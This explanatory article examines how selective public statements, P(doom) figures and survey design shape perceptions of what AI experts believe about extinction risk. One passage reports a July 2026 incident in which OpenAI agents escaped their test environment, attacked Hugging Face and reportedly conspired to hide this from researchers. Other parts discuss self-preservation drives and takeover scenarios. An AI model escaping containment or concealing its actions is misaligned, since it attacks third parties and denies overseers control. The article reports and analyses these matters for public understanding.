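# How prominent researchers' optimism and pessimism shape what people think experts believe about AI risk

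## Expert opinion, public statements and perceived consensus

AI risk is the potential for serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The term covers familiar dangers such as fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and dangers that nobody has yet seen. The gravest is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or that people permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. Those who fear this mostly picture systems far more capable than any human, pursuing some goal in ways that their makers did not intend and can no longer stop.

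Few people can judge for themselves how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Insurers can price fire cover using records of past fires, but human extinction has no past cases to count. Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments and accidents inside a handful of companies, and interpreting it takes training. Even technical training is not always enough. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety, the study of such dangers. About 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals.

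Most people ask what experts think about AI risk because that is easier than judging the risk themselves, and officials do the same. In September 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was among the experts at a closed briefing US lawmakers held on AI's dangers, as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). A week later, Hinton's colleague Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. Relying on experts in this way is sensible, but people hear only from the experts who speak out, and hardly anyone sees what experts as a group believe.

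### How belief, speech and impression come apart

Expert opinion here means the full spread of beliefs in a defined group of experts, including those who never speak publicly. Public statements are what some members of the group say in interviews, posts, open letters and testimony. Perceived consensus is how much a person believes the experts agree. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to estimate a percentage, such as the percentage of AI researchers who think AI could cause human extinction.

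An example with invented numbers shows how expert opinion, public statements and perceived consensus can differ. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very alarmed about AI, 100 dismiss the danger, and 800 are uncertain or somewhere in between. People with strong views have more reason to speak publicly, so suppose 30% of the alarmed and 30% of the dismissive do so, compared with 1% of the rest.

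| Group | Researchers | Share who speak publicly | Voices heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very alarmed | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Dismissive | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Uncertain or in between | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 |

Suppose that 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers hold views at one of two extremes and the other 800 are in the middle. If 30% of those at the extremes speak publicly but only 1% of the middle group does, the public hears 68 voices, and 60 of them (88%) come from the extremes, which make up only 20% of the field. If 5% of the middle group spoke, the extremes' share of the voices would drop to 60%. It would fall to 20% only if everyone were equally likely to speak.

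People can then misjudge expert consensus in several ways. A viewer who hears a fair sample of the 68 voices will conclude that the field has split into two hostile camps. Another, whose favourite programme invites mostly alarmed guests, will conclude that experts agree there is a danger, and a third, who hears mostly unworried guests, will conclude that they agree there is none. All three are wrong about the field, even if every speaker was sincere.

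There is some reason to think the real debate leans the same way. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and describe a public debate in which a few technology leaders and prominent scientists drown out the people who do the work. Based on the sociology of earlier technologies, they also expect those closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step removed. This supports the direction of the invented example but not its numbers.

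The same researcher can also say different things in public and in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the media but voice fear in private. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) carried the remark. This is one man's account of private conversations, and it is hard to check. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030 but grants that Coxon is well placed to report what people at the two companies commonly think. Marcus complains that the media rarely separate what those people think from whether they are right.

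### The best-known voices

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun are three of the most quoted people on AI risk. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI, but they no longer agree about its risks.

Hinton, who has since also won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the coming decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, founded the non-profit LawZero to build AI that people can trust. In September 2026, he said that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (The Korea Times, 2026, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*). LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, said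 he is not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

Hinton and LeCun drew different conclusions from an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hinton told an interviewer that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. He sees this as an early case of systems that care about the goal and not about people. LeCun blamed bad engineering. In his view, the agents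 did what their operators had asked, inside "leaky and horribly designed" enclosures. Field found a similar split among less famous experts. Their answers clustered around two views, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they cannot, and an expert's opinion on catastrophic risk tended to go with the view they held.

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, holds views on AI risk similar to Hinton's and Bengio's. In June 2026 he warned of existential danger and said that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

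Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption they see in both utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is something like a separate species. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet instead. Some readers misunderstood the word "normal", so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

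Several heads of the leading AI companies warn about the product they sell. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone furthest. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, lists his warnings, which range from bioweapons to the end of humanity. In September 2026, Amodei called on laboratories and governments to pace the development of the most advanced systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, backed that call. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the leadership in August 2026, and Demis Hassabis, for years its public face, became chair (Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). In contrast to Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of these companies use, told CBS News that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years are irresponsible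 and have no basis in science (CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

### Hope for benefits and fear of catastrophe

Labeling researchers optimists or pessimists, or in ruder online terms accelerationists or doomers, can conflate how much good they expect AI to do with how likely they think it is to end in disaster. A person's view on the first does not settle their view on the second. Someone may consistently think it 90% likely that AI leads to cures for major diseases and 10% likely that it later kills everyone.

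In an October 2026 interview, Hinton said that people should not refuse AI because of its risks, since its value in science, medicine and education is already too great, according to the Chinese account in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Ma reports that he wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", but said in the same speech that he was confident of building AI that stays under human control (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). His confidence is about what people could achieve if they changed course, so it is compatible with a grim forecast for the present one.

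Less famous researchers also commonly hold both views. In a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 40.9% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. So even if most researchers say that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, readers can't infer from a positive headline how likely those researchers think extinction is.

People can also mistake a low estimate of extinction risk for confidence in AI. Marcus thinks that AI already causes real harm and that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen says he fears that some humans will use AI to oppress and kill others. Even Huang said in September 2026 that laboratories should not release AI they do not control.

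### What a P(doom) figure means

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field illustrates the range of estimates with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

Such a number is a degree of belief rather than a measurement, as Hinton acknowledges. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he said that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. A month later he explained that he wasn't forecasting anything specific and only wanted to convey that the risk is serious, since nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang objects that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. He is right, but the objection applies equally to an estimate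 of zero.

Two quoted figures may also describe different events. Some speakers mean the death of everyone. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked instead about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a world where people survive but have no say in their future. Looser wording is common. The title of Benthall (2026), *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, quotes the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and Benthall asks what could be as bad as extinction. He starts from a standard formula that multiplies a hazard by the value and the vulnerability of what is exposed to it. In discussions of AI extinction, what is exposed is clearly all future human life, but the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague to use in a calculation.

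The estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade, as Franzen reports. (凤凰网 credits the same estimate to Coxon, so even the name attached to a figure can change when it is repeated.) Hinton's 10% to 20% sounds higher, but it covers "the coming decades". If that means thirty years and the danger is the same in every year, a 10% risk per decade leaves a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of getting through all three decades, and so a 27% chance of extinction. On those assumptions, Hubinger is more worried than Hinton. The assumptions may well be wrong, since Hinton now thinks the danger could arrive within ten years, where he once expected thirty to fifty.

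Many figures also depend on an unstated condition. One person may give the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AI that surpasses human experts, while another gives the chance of catastrophe overall. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance that such AI arrives by some date, and a 20% chance of disaster if it does. That researcher can truthfully quote either 20% or 10%.

Comparing one person's figures over time requires the same care. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton spoke in 2023 of a roughly 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, and he raised the number a year later. He now gives 10% to 20% for extinction, which is a narrower category because people can survive a catastrophe. If the reported wording is exact, his estimate of extinction has therefore risen by more than the two numbers suggest.

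## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Two surveys about the same catastrophe can get different results because different people answered them. Nobody holds a qualification in estimating the risk of human extinction, so survey researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. Some invite authors from AI conferences, who know how the systems work. Others invite people who study AI's dangers for a living, or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

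| Group | Year | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in AI safety | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | about 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

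The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the tournament. The experts' figure comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and the superforecasters' figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Differences in question wording explain part of the spread in the table. For example, the safety leaders' question did not specify a cause, so their 25% may include catastrophes that have little to do with AI. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of eight.

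### Conference authors and Pew's "AI experts"

Researchers who publish at AI conferences know how to build and test AI systems, but few of them estimate the chance of catastrophes as part of their work. They also have a stake in those estimates, since their field could shrink if governments restricted it.

Some surveys define experts much more broadly. For its April 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center counted anyone in the United States as an expert if their work related to AI and they had presented or published at one of 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS (a leading research conference), a conference on fairness and accountability, and the AI in Finance Summit New York. A theorist, an ethicist and a bank's head of AI could all qualify, though they know very different things and have different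 reasons to like or dislike the technology.

Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people and got 1,013 replies, about 13%. The first invitations drew so few replies that Pew waited for the autumn term, rewrote the email and offered a $25 gift card. Pollsters normally correct for missing replies by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but Pew couldn't do that because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. In Pew's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Brian Kennedy answered "No" when an interviewer asked whether the sample represented all AI experts.

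Pew Research Center found that 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect, which implies that about three-quarters of the expert respondents were men. If half had been women and the rates for men and women had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

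The 56% also does not measure opinion on existential risk. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 70% of the experts were highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 25% about job losses. Their list of concerns does not include extinction or loss of control.

A similarly mixed panel sounded much gloomier when asked about harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts gave each of the 24 listed risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, a broader category than extinction. The panel had 272 members from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan (2026), and two of them worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Someone who read only this study's headline would get the opposite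 impression of AI experts' mood from someone who read only Pew's, even though the two panels may not have disagreed.

### Safety specialists

AI safety specialists know the arguments about existential risk best. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were about to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

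Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

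In the same survey, the median respondent gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an even chance of existing by 2033. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.25).

Other experts expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median date in spring 2026 as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century at all. The definitions of AGI differ, but they are unlikely to explain the 17-year gap on their own. The panel's AGI only has to do non-physical work, which should make the date earlier,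 but it also has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, which should make the date later. The leaders of AI companies are even further from the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

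Safety specialists have an interest too, since their jobs and grants depend on other people taking the danger seriously. But their spending priorities don't look simply self-interested. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the field's classic worry, AI systems taking over on their own, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came top, though the field also employs people to do that work.

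A more serious problem is self-selection. People who think the risk is high are more likely to choose to work on it than people who think it negligible. The organisers warned of this when they published the results. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them memos promoting those ideas. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

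Selection can have a large effect even without invitations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk on AI risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the figure for conference authors. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

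None of this makes the safety leaders' 25% wrong. People who fear earthquakes may be more likely to become seismologists, but that doesn't make their measurements worse, and they can check their forecasts against real earthquakes. Safety specialists have no such record to check against, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the 25% comes from years of study and how much from the outlook that led people into the field.

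### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the leading AI companies can see what unreleased systems do, often months before anyone else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to find out whether this early access changes what researchers expect. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

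The interviews were about AI that does AI research. If each generation of AI could build a better one faster than the last, capabilities might grow explosively and without human help. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about how close it was. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvements. Academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs.

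The two groups also worked in very different environments. Company researchers described regular discussions of these scenarios, which their leaders encouraged. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem, and another said that academics who raise it risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics are expected to criticise and seem ignorant if they don't. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion.

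*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an article about the interviews, lists three explanations that participants gave for the gap. Believers may be more likely to join the companies, company staff have seen first-hand how AI exceeded expectations, and their employers have a strong incentive to exaggerate to investors. Outsiders should move towards the company view if first-hand experience is the main cause, but they have much less reason to if the main cause is recruitment or hype.

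Interviews alone cannot settle this, but the 2022 tournament offers some independent evidence about the pace of progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's experts had given only an 8.6% chance of this happening so early, and its superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who expected faster progress were right about that, but they aren't necessarily right about danger, since AI can improve quickly and remain under control.

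The study is also small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Some of those contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the work. Field alone devised the categories for analysing the transcripts. The sample included seven current company researchers and nine academics, so a few different participants could have changed the pattern.

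### Whether unconcerned researchers simply know less

Field's 2025 survey suggests that experts also disagree because many of them have not read the safety literature. He invited 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors, but he also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and members of a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Very few respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship. They made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people if all 111 answered the career question. However, the published career percentages exactly fit 86 answers, which would mean there were eight.

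The two views of AI that Field found are clusters of answers to nine statements. People in the "controllable tool" cluster agreed that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

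These are tendencies, and many people do not fit fully into either. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless describes Field's clusters as two polarised camps, one with a low P(doom) and one with a high one, although Field does not report P(doom) for his respondents.

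The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. However, Field's abstract overstates how unfamiliar the sample was. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper gives 21% as the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. The paper's table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. An argument for giving unconcerned researchers' current estimates less weight would go further, claiming that they know the safety literature less well, that this is why they are unconcerned, and that reading it would make their estimates more accurate.

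There is some evidence that people unconcerned about AI risk know the literature less well, but the difference is modest. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Another of Field's comparisons looks more impressive, but it relies on only about 25 respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people). Of these, 15%, or about four people, agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents. The eight safety researchers may also have widened the gap. Their average answer was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all eight knew the term, then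 about four of the other 17 who knew it agreed, or nearly a quarter.

It is harder still to show that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, because people who already fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the first few papers unconvincing may stop. Field tested whether reading changes minds by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI and, for comparison, a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the argument, because respondents read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

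In a longer test with a similar result, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews points out that if missing information had caused the disagreement, so much exposure to the other side's case should have moved people further than it did. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, though, so AI researchers might have reacted differently.

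Even if reading the literature did make researchers more worried, it would improve their estimates only if the literature is sound. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't evidence for astrology. AI safety, unlike astrology, has experimental results, but knowing its vocabulary still isn't enough. Researchers can also have the idea without knowing the term. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least some of the 63% who barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" already believed something close to it.

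Building AI and forecasting its effects on the world are different skills, so a brilliant engineer may have no special insight into extinction risk. The same is true of someone who has read every safety paper, and nobody has yet shown which group forecasts this risk better. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, and their accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to their beliefs about existential risk.

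So the conclusion is too strong. If a researcher who has never come across the counterarguments says that we can always switch a dangerous AI off, readers can reasonably discount that claim, but they have much less reason to discount the researcher's doubts as a whole. Otherwise a critic could, for the same reason, dismiss the safety researchers, who knew some standard machine-learning techniques less well than Field's other respondents did.

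### Whether company staff are too biased to count

People sometimes dismiss company researchers with a similar argument, that their opinions reflect the money and status they have at stake, so outsiders should ignore them. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This is the kind of difference we would expect if interests influenced opinions.

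As with familiarity, this correlation has several possible causes. Working for a company may bias people in its favour. People who trust companies may also be more likely to work for one, or staff may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. Academics can have something to lose too. One interviewee claimed that they avoid talking about advanced AI for fear of losing funding.

It is also unclear whether a company's interests would push its researchers toward alarm or reassurance. A company that needs investors gains when people believe its AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, and a company that wants to avoid regulation gains when people believe its AI is safe. A critic can therefore dismiss alarmed researchers as hyping the technology and calm ones as lobbying against regulation. If the critic would have dismissed either view, the dismissal is not evidence about which is true.

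Company staff's interests are still a good reason to check what they say, particularly in public. The participants in Field and colleagues' interviews spoke anonymously, which removed much of the motive to please an employer, though people can come to sincerely believe what benefits them financially. How much weight to give staff depends on the question, since they are well placed to describe what unreleased systems can do but less well placed to judge whether their own employer is being careful enough.

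## How survey questions produce agreement or disagreement

Surveys of similar experts can leave opposite impressions if their questions differ. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 authors from five leading AI conferences and one journal how probable various outcomes were. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

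In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the responses, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
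| Date | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Whom the team invited | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Question | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
| Result | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 3% named existential risk |
| General outlook | 68% thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones | 87% thought benefits outweigh or balance risks |

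The same people could have produced both results without changing their views, so the difference doesn't show that either team made a mistake. Both surveys found a positive general outlook. Part of the gap between UCL's 87% and AI Impacts' 68% is probably because UCL's figure includes people who thought that benefits and risks balance out.

### Probability and priority

A researcher can believe both that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that it is almost certain to help criminals. This researcher would answer "5%" when AI Impacts asks for a probability and "criminals" when UCL asks for the greatest worry, so the same beliefs would contribute to an alarming headline about the first survey and a reassuring headline about the second.

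Responses about misinformation show how much the question format matters. AI Impacts asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information such as deepfakes. When UCL asked for a single worry, about 9% named misinformation. Neither that 9% nor the 3% for existential risk measures how many researchers are concerned about those risks, because respondents could name only one worry.

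UCL's 3% also depends on how the team categorized the answers. Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Karanam acknowledges that this took subjective judgment. "Existential risk" ranked sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people. The worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control had a separate category, "Alignment and control", with 4.0%.

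Since loss of control is the usual explanation of how AI could cause extinction, the team could reasonably have merged the two categories. Together they would cover up to 7.4% of answers, enough for fourth place, just ahead of jobs at 7.1%. But similar merging would enlarge other categories too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which the team also counted separately. Under any of these groupings, existential risk was the main worry of a minority.

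The two results are compatible, but the contrast between them is surprising. Between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million expected deaths, far more than fraud or fake news could plausibly cause. Researchers who worried in proportion to expected harm would name extinction first, but hardly any of UCL's respondents did.

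One explanation is that researchers, like other people, worry more about dangers that are close and familiar. Another is that many of them are not very confident in their 10% estimate. AI Impacts' own data give the second explanation some support, since only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. UCL's survey is therefore good evidence that extinction is not the first thing most researchers think of, but not that they are unconcerned about it.

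### What a median of 5% means

Suppose nine researchers estimate the probability that AI causes extinction, and their answers are 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, 144% ÷ 9 = 16%. These answers are invented, but their median and mean are almost the same as those in AI Impacts' survey.

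If the most worried of the nine had answered 7% instead of 70%, the mean would have dropped to 9% and the median would have stayed at 5%. A few very worried people can raise the mean a lot, while the median depends only on the middle of the group. When answers range this widely, neither is the only correct summary. A journalist can make the survey sound more alarming by accurately quoting the mean, which is about three times the median.

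People sometimes read "median 5%" as "5% of researchers think AI will cause extinction", which makes a concern most respondents shared look like the view of a small fringe. A median of 5% means only that at least half of the group gave a probability of 5% or more. In the example, one researcher in nine (11%) thinks extinction more likely than not, and five in nine (56%) give it a chance of at least 5%. In AI Impacts' survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction.

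A similar mistake seems to have happened in July 2026 with a different survey. According to the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. But according to the article's summary, respondents estimated a 20% chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years. If every scientist had answered 20%, "one in five" would describe neither the share who saw a considerable danger (all of them) nor the share who expected the catastrophe (none).

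The headlines of January 2024 avoided this mistake, but they mentioned only extinction, while the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists this combined wording among the survey's real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's method that she published on 31 October 2025. She cannot tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she suspects that the share for extinction is low.

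### How the wording changed the answers

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Each respondent answered the question about long-run outcomes and, at random, one of three questions about extinction. Because the assignment was random, differences between the three groups' answers are mostly due to the wording.

| What respondents estimated in October 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
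|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad", as one of five outcomes that add up to 100% | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

Respondents gave extinction through loss of control of AI a higher mean probability than extinction from AI in general, and twice the median. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction (people could also use it to design a weapon). AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps a disaster seems more likely when the question hints at how it would happen.

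The doubled median makes this effect look bigger than it was. People often answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one to the other. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median, and with it the figure a headline writer would have used, from 5% to 10%.

Respondents gave the lowest estimates for a very bad outcome when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They had to assume that somebody will build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes milder than extinction. Both features should have raised the estimates, but the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must also assign probabilities to good and neutral outcomes than when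 they are asked about it alone.

Wording had even more influence on forecasts of when such machines would be possible. Some respondents estimated the probability for a given year, and the others named a year for a given probability. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the combined forecast was 2116 instead of 2047, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

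Karger and colleagues (2023), whose work Grace and colleagues cite, found the most extreme effect of this kind among college graduates. Some of the graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave ordinary percentages.

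If AI researchers are equally easy to sway, their 5% means very little. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one study with this result. Her first point is persuasive for people who already have a tiny number in mind, but less so for people who have no number in mind until they see the question, which may describe many of her respondents.

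The answers a survey offers matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objects that respondents had to choose among them. An expert who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described would have had to pick it anyway, and would have seemed to expect more than they did.

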